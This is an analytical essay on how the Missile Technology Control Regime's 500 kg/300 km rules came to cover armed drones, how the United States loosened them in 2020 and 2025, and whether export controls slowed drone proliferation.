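# The Missile Technology Control Regime's treatment of armed drones as a precedent for controlling autonomous weapons

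## How a rule for nuclear-capable missiles came to cover drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states to limit exports of missiles and large drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Seven governments announced it in 1987, mainly with missiles in mind. Its rules also covered uncrewed aircraft, so they already applied to large armed drones when these appeared in the early 2000s.

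People concerned with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, look at the MTCR's treatment of drones because governments might also use export controls on those weapons. Governments wrote the regime around the hardware of the 1980s and then applied it to drones, which are rather different. The United States loosened how it applies the regime to drones in 2020 and again in 2025, without any change to the agreed text.

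### How the regime works

A supplier regime is a group of exporting states that agree among themselves, without buyers, on what to restrict and apply the restrictions through their national laws. The MTCR's first suppliers were the G7 countries. On 16 April 1987, the White House (1987) announced that the United States was adopting the policy together with Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom.

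The United States began pushing for talks in late 1982, after several years of worrying missile activity abroad. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), a critical paper from a Washington think tank, lists missile tests by South Korea, Taiwan and Libya between 1978 and 1980 and an Iraqi attempt to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979. American officials could have treated missile sales as ordinary arms trade, like sales of fighter aircraft, but they treated them as a step in the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of the regime's strictness follows from that decision.

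The MTCR is an informal association, not a treaty. It has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates its working papers, according to the annex handbook that the US government produces for licensing officials (MTCR, 2017). The 35 member states, called partners, make joint decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to the rules. Each government rules on its own exports, however, and nobody can penalise it for a bad decision, because the regime has no verification or enforcement requirements (Alberque and Wright, 2021, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*).

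The regime's Guidelines set out how governments should decide on exports, and its Annex lists the items covered, in two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets, and the plants that make them. Category II is a much longer list of engines, propellants, materials, electronics and less capable delivery systems, many with civilian uses. Partners review Category II exports case by case and have considerable latitude.

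For Category I items, the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* prescribe a "strong presumption to deny", which a partner may overcome only on rare occasions. The partner must first obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government, and must itself take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. Exports are still possible, but governments have to "work to yes", as an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2020) put it. The presumption also holds regardless of the export's purpose, a phrase missing from the same paragraph of the original version, the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987). A large drone for tracking hurricanes therefore faces the same presumption as a cruise missile.

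Factories get harsher treatment still. Until further notice, partners will not authorise the export of Category I production facilities. Gormley and Speier (2003), in *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles*, give the obvious reason, that a regime against proliferation should not be creating new suppliers. (Richard Speier knew the rules from the inside, having helped to design and negotiate them at the Pentagon.)

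The regime also has a "no undercut" policy, meant to stop one partner from quietly taking an order that another has refused. CSIS describes it as a commitment by all partners to deny whatever any one of them has denied. Gormley and Speier describe a looser rule, under which partners respect each other's denials or consult before undercutting them. Their description is probably the better one, given Speier's role, and it would allow a partner to make the sale after consulting.

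### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

In a first-hand account of the negotiations, part of which CSIS reprints, Speier dates the threshold's numbers to a Defense Department working group that met on 3 June 1983. The group wanted to define a "nuclear-capable missile" by its payload, range and accuracy.

The payload figure came from a staff member of Z Division, which worked on nonproliferation at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload states of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group cautiously set the limit at 500 kg, near the bottom of that estimate. It based the range figure on Korea, the most compact theatre to which such missiles might spread. A planner there would want to place launchers well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it, which required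 a range of about 300 km.

The accuracy figure was 10 km, the radius of the circle in which half the shots land. A 20-kiloton weapon aimed at a spread-out city would begin to do significantly less damage at about that degree of inaccuracy. The 1987 Annex kept the figure as a limit on guidance sets but dropped it from the definition of a complete missile.

Alberque and Wright give a different origin for the 300 km threshold: the performance of the Soviet-designed Scud missile. Speier's version deserves more weight because he took part, although Vann Van Diepen, who later led US government work on the MTCR, cautions in a foreword that the account reflects its author's perspective, including a dislike of the State Department. The two accounts may be compatible. According to CSIS, the Scud was the only widely spread ballistic missile above the threshold in 1987, so a line drawn on a map of Korea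 also happened to cover the missile causing the most concern. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, reports a Canadian government explanation that fits this reading. Canada reasoned that new nuclear states would probably build heavy, crude warheads first, and that 300 km matched the distances in most likely theatres and was a workable line for export controls.

In all of these accounts, the numbers were based on a simple atomic bomb and the distance to its target, not on conventional weapons.

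### What the drafters foresaw

The rule's drafters deliberately included drones from the start. Item 1 of the U.S. government's *Equipment and Technology Annex* (1987) covers "unmanned air vehicle systems" above the threshold and expressly includes cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. The wording has barely changed since, and it now appears as item 1.A.2 of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). Alberque and Wright date the coverage of drones to 1992, but the 1987 list already included them. The regime's purpose did change in the early 1990s, expanding from nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones as well.

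There were good reasons to name drones in 1987. CNAS (2017), another Washington think tank, observed that the drones of that decade had a lot in common with missiles. Fortune's *The 1987 missile treaty holding back America's drone industry* (2013) supplies a phrase that fits a drone of that period: a cruise missile that comes back. A target drone is a pilotless aircraft that gunners shoot at for practice, and replacing its instruments with a warhead makes it a crude cruise missile. Gormley and Speier recount that Iraq had a programme in the 1980s to do roughly this with an Italian drone, the Mirach 600.

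The drafters do not seem to have anticipated the drones that mattered later, which were reusable, could circle over an area for a day or more, and carried small guided weapons. Gormley and Speier write that armed drones were "at best still on the drawing boards" when governments negotiated the major security agreements of the period. Common Dreams makes a similar point, that no drone of the kind people now have in mind met the 500 kg and 300 km limits when the regime began. The entry for drones therefore applied to few aircraft at first, but later drones were capable enough to meet the limits.

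By 2003 Gormley and Speier had recognized the mismatch. Demand for large drones came from militaries that wanted to apply force with great discrimination, which Gormley and Speier called "just the opposite of a mass destruction threat". But they did not conclude that the rule was wrong. A drone that can lift 500 kg can lift a nuclear weapon whatever its buyer intends, with weight to spare for decoys or for the extra fuel that a low or roundabout approach requires. They also feared that if partners relaxed the rule for drones, the makers of space rockets would want the same, and a space rocket is very nearly a ballistic missile. Their objection is sound if the capacity to carry a nuclear weapon is what should be controlled, but for most buyers of armed drones that capacity was irrelevant.

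The regime treats an aircraft very differently depending on whether it has a crew. The Guidelines exclude all manned aircraft, including bombers and fighters that can carry nuclear weapons further and more reliably than any drone. But if a manned aircraft is converted into a drone above the threshold, the 2024 Annex places both the converted aircraft and the conversion software in Category I.

### Smaller drones, and what counts as range

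The 500 kg figure made sense for nuclear warheads. Chemical and biological agents can do great harm in much smaller quantities, so in 1993 the partners added item 19.A.2, which has no minimum payload and covers drones that fall short of item 1.A.2 but can fly 300 km. The partners placed these drones in Category II and review their export case by case. If the exporting government judges that the buyer means to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial applies to them as well.

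The new item covered many drones. Gormley and Speier cite a survey that counted more than 600 types of drone in production in at least 40 countries and found that nearly 80 per cent of those types could fly more than 300 km one way.

Until 2002 the Annex did not specifically define payload or range. The partners then defined payload as the total mass a vehicle can carry or deliver that is not used to keep it flying. For an ordinary drone this includes cameras, radars and even a removable recovery parachute, as well as bombs. They defined range as the maximum one-way distance the vehicle can travel with full tanks, in still air, at its most economical speed and height. By this definition, a drone that always flies 500 km out and then returns has a range of at least 1,000 km.

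The definition also excludes any limit that comes from the data link, the radio connection an operator on the ground uses to control the aircraft. If the link fails at 200 km, the drone's range is still the distance its fuel would take it. This is sensible for a missile rule, since a buyer could load a pre-programmed route and do without the link. It also means that a drone's category doesn't depend on whether a human is controlling it.

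The partners weakened the new definitions when they adopted them by stating that the exporting government is solely responsible for determining range. Two governments could therefore, in principle, assign different ranges to the same aircraft.

### Trading fuel for payload

Governments also cannot determine a drone's category from the manufacturer's brochure alone. The Annex requires them to take account of the ability to trade range against payload, because a drone that carries less fuel can carry more payload.

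A hypothetical drone shows how trading fuel for payload can change a drone's category. It is advertised as carrying 400 kg for 1,200 km, which puts it below the 500 kg payload threshold. It burns 0.25 kg of fuel per kilometre, so it takes off with 300 kg of fuel and a combined load of 700 kg. If the operator replaces 150 kg of fuel with payload, the drone can carry 550 kg for 600 km. Both figures exceed the thresholds of 500 kg and 300 km, so the drone belongs in Category I.

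| Loading of the invented drone | Payload | Fuel | One-way range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 400 kg | 300 kg | 1,200 km |
| After the swap | 550 kg | 150 kg | 600 km |
| Just enough fuel for 300 km | 625 kg | 75 kg | 300 km |

The last row gives a general test, which is whether at least 500 kg is left after subtracting the fuel the drone needs to fly 300 km from the combined weight of its fuel and payload. Here 700 kg minus 75 kg leaves 625 kg, well above the threshold. The arithmetic is simplified, since fuel consumption varies with weight and speed, and a real assessment would also have to cover whether the airframe has the room and strength for the heavier payload. But it shows why a seller cannot escape Category I by quoting a modest payload.

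### A Reaper and a Shahed

The American MQ-9 Reaper began as an enlarged Predator, the Predator B. In 2003 Gormley and Speier described a planned long-winged version that would stay up for 42 hours with two external fuel tanks and 1,000 pounds (454 kg) of weapons, slightly under the 500 kg payload threshold for Category I. But the cameras also count towards payload, and an operator could replace some of the external fuel with more weapons. Even at 100 km/h, the aircraft would fly 4,200 km in 42 hours. This early design was therefore already a Category I system, and the Reaper in service carries a far heavier payload.

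The Shahed-136 is an Iranian drone that flies to its target and explodes there. Russia has used it in large numbers against Ukraine. Public estimates vary, but they generally put its total weight at around 200 kg, its warhead at around 50 kg and its range at well over 1,000 km. An aircraft that light could not carry a 500 kg payload, even if it traded fuel for payload. Its range still puts it under item 19.A.2, so a partner that made such a drone could export it after an ordinary case-by-case review. Iran is not a partner and has not agreed to conduct such reviews.

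The regime therefore controls the Shahed, which works like a missile, less strictly than the Reaper, which takes off from a runway and lands again. This makes sense for a rule about nuclear delivery, because only the Reaper could lift a simple nuclear warhead. A Reaper sold without missiles for surveillance stays in Category I, since its airframe can carry just as much as before. A later Annex item, on drones that spray aerosols, does mention autonomous flight, but the tests for large drones and for long-range ones depend only on weight and distance. A Shahed with software to pick its own targets would therefore remain in Category II, and a Reaper would remain in Category I even if its crew approved every shot.

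## How the United States loosened the rule without changing the text

American officials wanted looser rules for large drones long before they acted alone. According to Gormley and Speier, the Bush administration adopted a confidential interim policy on such exports in early 2002. Some time before 2008, the United States asked the other partners to redefine certain drones so that they fell outside Category I, and the partners refused. In *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, Van Diepen (2018) said they were right to refuse and called the proposal "premature and unnecessary".

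### Negotiations from 2017 to 2020

The next attempt began at the partners' plenary meeting in October 2017, where the United States presented a white paper on drone exports. In March 2018 it formally proposed to the regime's technical experts that partners treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II, which would exempt the drones from the strong presumption of denial. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) records that the proposal also contained a method for determining speed and a definition of "cruise missile". The definition mattered because cruise missiles would stay under the old rule.

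In April 2018 the Trump administration issued a new national policy on drone exports. It also gave the Secretary of State 60 days to prepare an initiative to update the MTCR Guidelines with the other members, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *US Government Aims to Ease Restrictions on Sales of US-Origin Unmanned Aerial*. The national policy left the presumption of denial in place, so relaxing it still depended on talks with those members.

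Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state who defended the eventual American decision, gives the fullest account of those talks in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He counts five meetings of technical experts, two of a smaller diplomatic forum and two full plenaries. During the talks, the Americans lowered the proposed limit to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles, and made an exception for stealthy drones. They put a revised proposal to the plenary in Auckland in October 2019 and again failed to get consensus.

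Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" and said a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist", presumably Russia, a partner in the regime, could hold up any reform. In Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reported "great and widespread opposition" among America's closest allies. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Ford was describing support for an agreed amendment, while Stohl was describing opposition to the United States going ahead without one.

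### The decision of July 2020

The United States went ahead on 24 July 2020, when the White House announced that President Trump had invoked "national discretion" to treat large drones that cannot exceed 800 km/h as Category II. These drones remained in Category I of the Annex, and only the way the United States reviewed their export changed. The speed limit also went back up from 700 to 800 km/h. According to Ford, the wider gap was unnecessary because the national policy excluded cruise missiles anyway.

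The State Department licenses exports of military drones and the Commerce Department licenses civilian ones, so Commerce had to change its own regulations, which it did on 12 January 2021, in the last days of the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021) added a note providing for case-by-case review of slow Category I drones and the controlled parts and technology for them. The bureau expected only about twenty more licence applications a year, since few American civilian drones were large enough to fall in Category I.

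The note defines the favoured drones by range, payload and speed alone. The assurance that cruise missiles remain restricted appears only in the explanatory text. A slow one-way attack drone, built like a Shahed but large enough to carry 500 kg, would meet all three criteria. Officials could still refuse to license it, but only on other grounds.

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy.

### Ford's argument

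Ford argues that a presumption can be overcome. Courts presume a defendant innocent, but prosecutors can overcome that presumption with evidence; otherwise nobody could ever be found guilty. The Guidelines likewise set a presumption against Category I exports without forbidding them, and leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". In Ford's view, most partners had confused the presumption with a prohibition, and they had said very little about when, if ever, they considered it overcome.

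Ford argues that slow drones pose little nuclear threat because a state that wanted to deliver a nuclear weapon would most likely use a high-performance cruise missile. He adds that countries outside the regime also sell slow drones, so a partner that refuses a sale loses it to a supplier that cares less about who uses the aircraft and how. He concludes that a government may declare the presumption overcome for slow drones as a class, provided it still examines each sale.

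The argument is weakest when it moves from single cases to a whole class. A standing exception for most of the large drones then on the market is hard to reconcile with the "rare occasions" of the Guidelines. Ford's courtroom comparison weakens his argument, because prosecutors overcome the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, and a court that suspended it in advance for a whole class of defendants would have changed the rule. Ford himself writes that faster drones will remain unexportable "except on rare occasions", which implies that exports of slower ones will not be limited to rare occasions.

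The United States no longer starts its review of drone sales from a presumption of denial, which was the main thing that separated Category I from Category II. Every sale still goes through an individual review, and the Guidelines leave the judgement to the exporter. If few sales pass that review, exports could remain rare in practice.

The speed limit is a separate problem because the Annex has no speed criterion for complete drones. The United States had asked its partners to add one, but they had not agreed. In Ford's defence, governments are meant under the Guidelines to consider how much a transfer could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, and speed is relevant to that. A low speed can reasonably count in favour of a particular sale. But using speed to sort aircraft before any sale is proposed is closer to the amendment the partners had declined to adopt.

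A slow drone can still be dangerous. Gormley and Speier pointed out in 2003 that airborne warning radars filter out slow targets near the ground to avoid overloading their displays. They also cited modelling in which a cruise missile releasing a biological agent along a level flight path covered at least ten times the lethal area that a ballistic missile could. A slow drone can fly the same way. However, the Congressional Research Service cites RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 that played down the risk of drones serving as such weapons. Ford's premise is fairly convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for biological ones.

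### Three drones and the 800 km/h line

The Reaper is well below the speed limit. Gormley and Speier gave the early Predator B an airspeed of about 260 knots, or roughly 480 km/h. The Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, has a jet engine, but its long, slender wings are designed for endurance, and public sources put its top speed at around 600 km/h. It therefore also passes, and both drones would have passed at the 700 km/h limit that the United States had offered its partners. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) lists both among the aircraft that the new policy would help.

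A jet drone built to accompany crewed fighters has to fly at about 900 km/h at high altitude to keep up with a fighter cruising at 0.85 times the speed of sound. The 2020 policy left such a drone under the full presumption of denial, together with cruise missiles, if it could also carry 500 kg for 300 km.

The speed threshold therefore favoured the surveillance and strike drones that American companies were already making, but not the faster type that air forces wanted next. Speed is also a poor measure of what a drone can do in combat. A Reaper can kill people as precisely as a faster aircraft can, and may well be the better weapon for a buyer fighting insurgents.

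### The changes of 2025

On 3 January 2025, in the last weeks of his presidency, Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 28. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it took effect immediately and that the government did not publish the full text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promised more flexibility in reviewing exports of "certain" Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to "certain partners with strong export control systems". The memorandum thus went well beyond drones, and it eased exports based on who the buyer was rather than on the drone's speed, as the 2020 policy had done.

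Van Diepen, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, compared the Biden administration's new policy with the one in force since 1993. He concluded that the new policy apparently ended a traditional American ban on all Category I exports to countries outside the regime. It also made it possible for the United States to help some partners with their own missile programmes, which it had generally avoided doing.

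Analysts disagree about how the memorandum affected the ban on exporting factories. Van Diepen read it as reaffirming the ban. *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025), from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that the fact sheet excludes only "complete production facilities" with everything needed to build a Category I system independently. Under that wording, a plant that made most of a missile might be exportable. The Australian reading fits the published language better, though only the unpublished text could settle the question.

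The second Trump administration went further on drones. In April 2025 an executive order told the Secretaries of State and Defense to re-evaluate the MTCR's restrictions. On 3 September the State Department notified key congressional committees of a new policy, and on 15 September it announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an unnamed official who said the aim was to make the United States "the premier drone provider" in place of Turkey and China.

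The announcement had no speed limit, so the jet drone that failed the 2020 test would now get the same kind of review as an F-16. Ford's argument does not cover this step, because he justified an exception for slow, low-threat drones and promised that advanced combat drones would stay under the presumption of denial. Reviewing drones like fighters comes close to deleting the Annex's entry for drones for American exports.

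Saudi Arabia was probably the most immediate beneficiary. It asked for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers in spring 2025. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) reported that the September change made the sale possible, and that the sale could form part of a $142 billion arms deal announced in May.

It is odd that the sale needed a new interpretation, because the Reaper flies well below 800 km/h and so, on paper, had not faced the presumption of denial since 2020. Officials may never have fully applied the 2020 policy. The obstacle may also have been political, since Washington had refused earlier Saudi requests for large drones and many in Congress objected to Saudi air strikes on civilians in Yemen. The old interpretation did not block every sale in the region. *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025)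 notes that the United States approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March 2025, six months before the change.

American policy has kept moving in the same direction. *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (CPM Defence Network, 30 August 2026) reported that the United States wanted to strengthen its drone exports.

None of these changes amounted to free trade in large drones:

| Change | What the United States loosened | What it left in force | Source |
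|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 policy | Presumption of denial for large drones slower than 800 km/h | The presumption for cruise missiles and faster drones; advance notice to partners of Category I exports; American consent before a buyer arms an unarmed drone; the ban on production facilities | Ford |
| January 2021 rule | The same presumption for civilian drones, their parts and technology | A licence requirement; denial where the drone is meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction | Bureau of Industry and Security |
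| January 2025 memorandum | Review of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets for selected countries | General refusal to support military missile programmes outside the regime; the ban on complete production facilities | White House |
| September 2025 policy | Review of drones under missile rules | Case-by-case review under the general arms transfer policy, including nonproliferation factors | Congressional Research Service |

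The remaining controls can still stop a sale. Kuramitsu notes that at the time of the September announcement, the United States was withholding large drones from Ukraine because it feared Russia would capture the technology.

### Missile or aircraft?

The September decision stems from an older dispute over whether a reusable drone is an aircraft. Horowitz (2017), a political scientist who studies military technology, argued that it is, because it takes off, watches or shoots, and returns. He conceded that someone could load a nuclear weapon on a drone and crash it into a city, but the same is true of any aircraft, and the regime exempts crewed ones. As a result, the United States found it harder to sell a NATO ally an unarmed Reaper than an F-35. Horowitz therefore proposed exempting drones as well, possibly with a separate agreement on their export.

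Gormley and Speier had found armed drones harder to classify when they compared several arms control treaties. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured a cruise missile's range to its "point of impact", which a returning drone does not have. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited "combat aircraft" without saying whether they needed a pilot. A large armed drone might fall outside the first treaty and inside the second, or it might be something new that neither covered. For export controls, though, they thought the classification mattered less than the payload. A large armed drone exists to deliver weapons, so in their view it poses the same proliferation threat as a cruise missile.

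Horowitz describes how buyers use drones, while Gormley and Speier describe how buyers could use them. It makes sense to base a rule against nuclear delivery on what a system can do, but the MTCR has never done so consistently, since it leaves out bombers. Horowitz explains this omission by saying that aircraft are too widespread for export controls to contain. If large drones become equally common, the same reasoning will apply to them, whatever they are called.

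A government can treat drones as aircraft and still restrict their sale. Dent and Rumley, both former Pentagon officials, welcomed the September change but wanted it paired with strict nonproliferation conditions for buyers and robust oversight.

### The warnings about precedent

Gormley and Speier foresaw much of this in 2003. They advised governments to keep the Category I rule and work within its allowance for rare exports. Instead of selling large drones, a supplier could own and operate them and sell the customer only the service, such as live video. They drafted a looser rule as a last resort, but excluded drones designed to carry weapons because they saw no reasonably safe way to relax controls on those. They also expected controls on space rockets to weaken next.

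In 2018 Van Diepen was more worried about missiles. China was already building large ballistic and cruise missiles for conventional war, and other countries were likely to want them too. A partner that allowed drone exports because the buyers used drones conventionally would find it hard to reject the same argument for missiles. Horowitz had also warned that members could cite drone exports to justify selling missiles. He thought this was a reason to remove drones from the regime, so that nobody could make the comparison.

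The memorandum of January 2025 loosened American controls on both space rockets and missiles, less than five years after the exception for drones. That sequence fits the warnings well but does not prove that one step caused the other, because the White House gave other reasons, including cooperation in space and the AUKUS defence pact with Australia and Britain. However, the memorandum relied on the same kind of national discretion as the 2020 decision, which was by then a familiar method.

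Other governments can also loosen the rule without changing its text. In 2020 the White House invited all MTCR members to adopt its new standard, so it clearly wanted to set some kind of precedent. But a partner that accepts the American reasoning could still set a different speed limit or export to different countries. Van Diepen wrote that the 2025 memorandum would make it harder for Washington to stop other countries from using their own discretion to help America's adversaries, especially with technology labelled as being for space launch.

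Ford answered such worries by arguing that refusing to adapt is also dangerous, because institutions that cannot bend "risk shattering". That is a serious reason to amend the regime but a weaker reason to act alone, because the consensus requirement lets other partners object before a change takes effect. Van Diepen still valued the requirement for that reason, despite having dealt with its frustrations for years.

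### The complaint that the reforms did too little

Tom Karako, who wrote the CSIS paper on the regime, makes the opposite objection, calling the changes "too little, too late". The State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the guidance for the 2020 policy, and in his account the process added delays and conditions. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), the transcript of a panel discussion, he doubted that anyone had implemented that policy as intended. He thought the Biden memorandum had the widest reach, but it kept the presumption of denial and the ban on factories. The September 2025 change apparently did not apply to missiles.

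Karako wants a presumption of approval for close allies that covers drones, missiles and help with building missiles. His case depends on a judgement that American allies' need for large numbers of conventional missiles now outweighs the world's need for restraint in selling them. If so, there is little reason to treat a drone that flies at 700 km/h differently from one that flies at 900 km/h. Two Republican members of the House introduced a bill in May 2025 that would go part of the way towards his proposal, by removing the presumption of denial for NATO members, other major allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

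His point about implementation is useful even to people who reject his aims. The United States Studies Centre found a similar problem with the 2025 memorandum, which does not publicly specify which countries qualify. Licensing officers tend to be cautious when the rules are vague, and companies may not pay for an application they expect to lose. A reinterpretation can therefore take years to change what the United States exports.

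## Whether the controls slowed the spread of armed drones

Arguments about loosening the MTCR usually depend on what it had already achieved. Some people credit it with holding back sales of armed drones, and others blame it for giving the market to China. Both sides often treat three separate claims as one: that the regime restrained its own members, that it slowed the spread of armed drones around the world, and that it helped rival suppliers grow. If the United States refused a sale and the buyer went to China instead, for example, the regime restrained a member and helped a rival but did not slow the spread of armed drones.

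### Whom the United States supplied

The evidence of restraint is strong for the United States. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) found that the United States exported armed drones to just one country, France, between 2011 and 2019. Britain had received its first American armed drone in 2007. According to Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), the Netherlands, Spain and Italy have since armed their American drones too. Inkstick's *Unmanned and Uncontrolled* also lists Belgium as a buyer. The lists differ partly because some count a country when it buys a drone that can carry weapons, and others only when it arms the drone.

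Category I recipients also include Japan, South Korea and NATO's jointly owned fleet, which all fly the unarmed Global Hawk. All the countries named so far are MTCR partners, which fits the traditional American ban on Category I exports to non-partners that Van Diepen described. Drone Wars notes that the United States has now agreed to supply India, a partner since 2016, and Taiwan, which is not a partner.

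Horowitz and Schwartz report on Good Authority, a political science website, that the Obama administration also refused requests from Jordan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Iraq for armed or advanced unarmed drones. The MTCR was probably not the only reason. A 2015 American policy also required buyers to promise to obey international humanitarian and human rights law and not to use the drones unlawfully against their own people.

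It is harder to show that the regime restrained other partners. Most of them did not make a large armed drone in those years, so they had no such exports to refuse. Turkey, a partner since 1997, did. Its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg and falls well below Category I. But Turkey has also exported the much larger Akıncı, with an advertised payload of around 1,500 kg, to several countries, including Pakistan and Azerbaijan, although the Guidelines allow such exports only on rare occasions.

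### How armed drones spread anyway

The main statistical study of who acquires armed drones is *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022). It uses an original dataset covering 1994 to 2019 to test what made a country more likely to pursue or obtain armed drones. Security threats such as terrorism explained only part of the pattern, and a country's type of government also mattered.

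According to their 2020 article, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, 11 of them from China. Nine of those 11 were not democracies in the year they first acquired armed drones. Overall, nondemocracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in that period. The article attributes this partly to supply, since China placed fewer conditions on buyers while the United States was turning down even some friendly democracies.

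The regime did not stop the spread of armed drones, but these numbers cannot be used to tell whether it slowed the spread, because the MTCR was in force throughout the 25 years of data and there is no earlier period to compare. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* judged that American export limits had not significantly slowed proliferation, because buyers could turn to China or Israel. That is persuasive for the 2010s but less so for the decade before, when the United States was already using armed Predators and hardly anyone else was selling anything similar. Some buyers probably waited several years longer than they would have if Washington had been willing to sell.

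Counting countries also says little about how many drones each one had. University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over about a decade. That is fewer than 14 per country. (SIPRI includes unarmed drones, which may be why it finds more than 11 buyers.)

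Drones spread much faster after that. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40 between 2018 and 2023, while the number of non-state groups that had carried out a drone attack rose from six to 91. Many of these groups adapt small commercial drones, which the MTCR's range and payload limits do not cover.

### What the 86 per cent measures

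In October 2026 several news outlets reported, from SIPRI data, that the United States and Iran accounted for 86 per cent of the world's military drone exports between 2022 and 2025. The Greek news report *SIPRI* (Δημητράτος, 2026) puts American exports at 7,592 drones and Iranian exports at 6,800. It mistakenly gives the two countries' combined total as 16,822. Their exports add up to 14,392, which is 86 per cent of 16,822, so 16,822 must be the world total.

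The 86 per cent in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) is the share of drones supplied by the United States and Iran, although a summary line attached to the piece describes it as the share that went to two war zones. About 95 per cent of the American drones went to Ukraine and 99 per cent of the Iranian ones to Russia, together roughly 83 per cent of the world total, and both sets went to the same war.

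The percentage is a share of units, so a small expendable drone counts as much as a Reaper. About 97 per cent of the drones were one-way attack drones or loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Only about 500 drones in four years were reusable. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* sets a minimum weight of 150 kg for reusable drones, and the count leaves out commercial models and the small first-person-view drones that soldiers steer through a camera. Few of the drones in the total could have carried close to 500 kg.

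SIPRI counts gifts and weapons made under licence as exports, so the figure also does not measure commercial success. Much of what the United States sent to Ukraine was military aid, and the Iranian total may include drones built in Russia, which now assembles Shaheds itself.

The figures for 2025 alone, 2,002 Iranian drones against 402 American ones, need particular caution. George, Djokic and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, SIPRI's yearly fact sheet, warn that growing secrecy about American exports to Ukraine makes reliable estimates difficult. By their measure, which gives more weight to more capable weapons, Iran supplied 0.3 per cent of all major arms exports in 2021–25, Turkey 1.8 per cent and the United States 42 per cent.

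Turkey looks far more important if one counts only reusable drones. It exported 381 military drones in 2022–2025, and the TB2 made up 58 per cent of its orders. If the TB2 had the same share of deliveries, it alone accounted for about two-fifths of all the reusable drones in SIPRI's count.

| Supplier | Relation to the MTCR | Drone exports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Partner | 381 drones to 28 countries in 2022–2025 | Δημητράτος |
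| China | Outside, but says it follows the guidelines | Armed drones to 11 countries in 2011–2019; exports of larger drones have since tailed off | Majalla; Drone Wars |
| Israel | Outside, but says it follows the guidelines | Armed drones to India, among other sales | Good Authority |
| Iran | Outside | 6,800 drones in 2022–2025, nearly all to Russia; larger drones used in Ethiopia and Sudan | Δημητράτος; Drone Wars |
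| UAE | Outside | Possibly armed drones to Sudan's armed forces | George and colleagues |

The entry for the UAE is the least certain. George and colleagues name it as one of five known suppliers of armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft to Sudan's armed forces, but they do not say which supplier provided which type of equipment.

### Did American refusals create the competitors?

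Tom Karako and the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, argue that the United States created its own competitors by refusing to sell armed drones. On this view, a country that cannot buy a Reaper buys a Chinese drone or develops its own. The rival supplier then gains money, a defence relationship and battlefield reports that help it improve its drones, while Washington loses the influence that comes with supplying spare parts and ammunition. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* similarly argues that the MTCR helped China enter the drone market.

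The best evidence for this comes from the Middle East, where Jordan, the UAE and Iraq all bought armed drones from China after the Obama administration had refused to sell them any. An expert quoted on the University of Pennsylvania page says Chinese companies feed "lessons learned back into their manufacturing".

But American export limits could have sent customers to foreign drone industries without creating those industries. China was developing its Wing Loong drone before Barack Obama took office, and its own armed forces wanted such aircraft. Israel was building military drones in the 1970s, before the regime existed. Iran began in the 1980s, during its war with Iraq, and no plausible American drone policy would have allowed sales to Tehran. Turkey is less clear-cut, because it asked for armed American drones and did not get them, but it had started work on its own large drone, the Anka,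 in 2004. Opposition in Congress also contributed substantially to that refusal.

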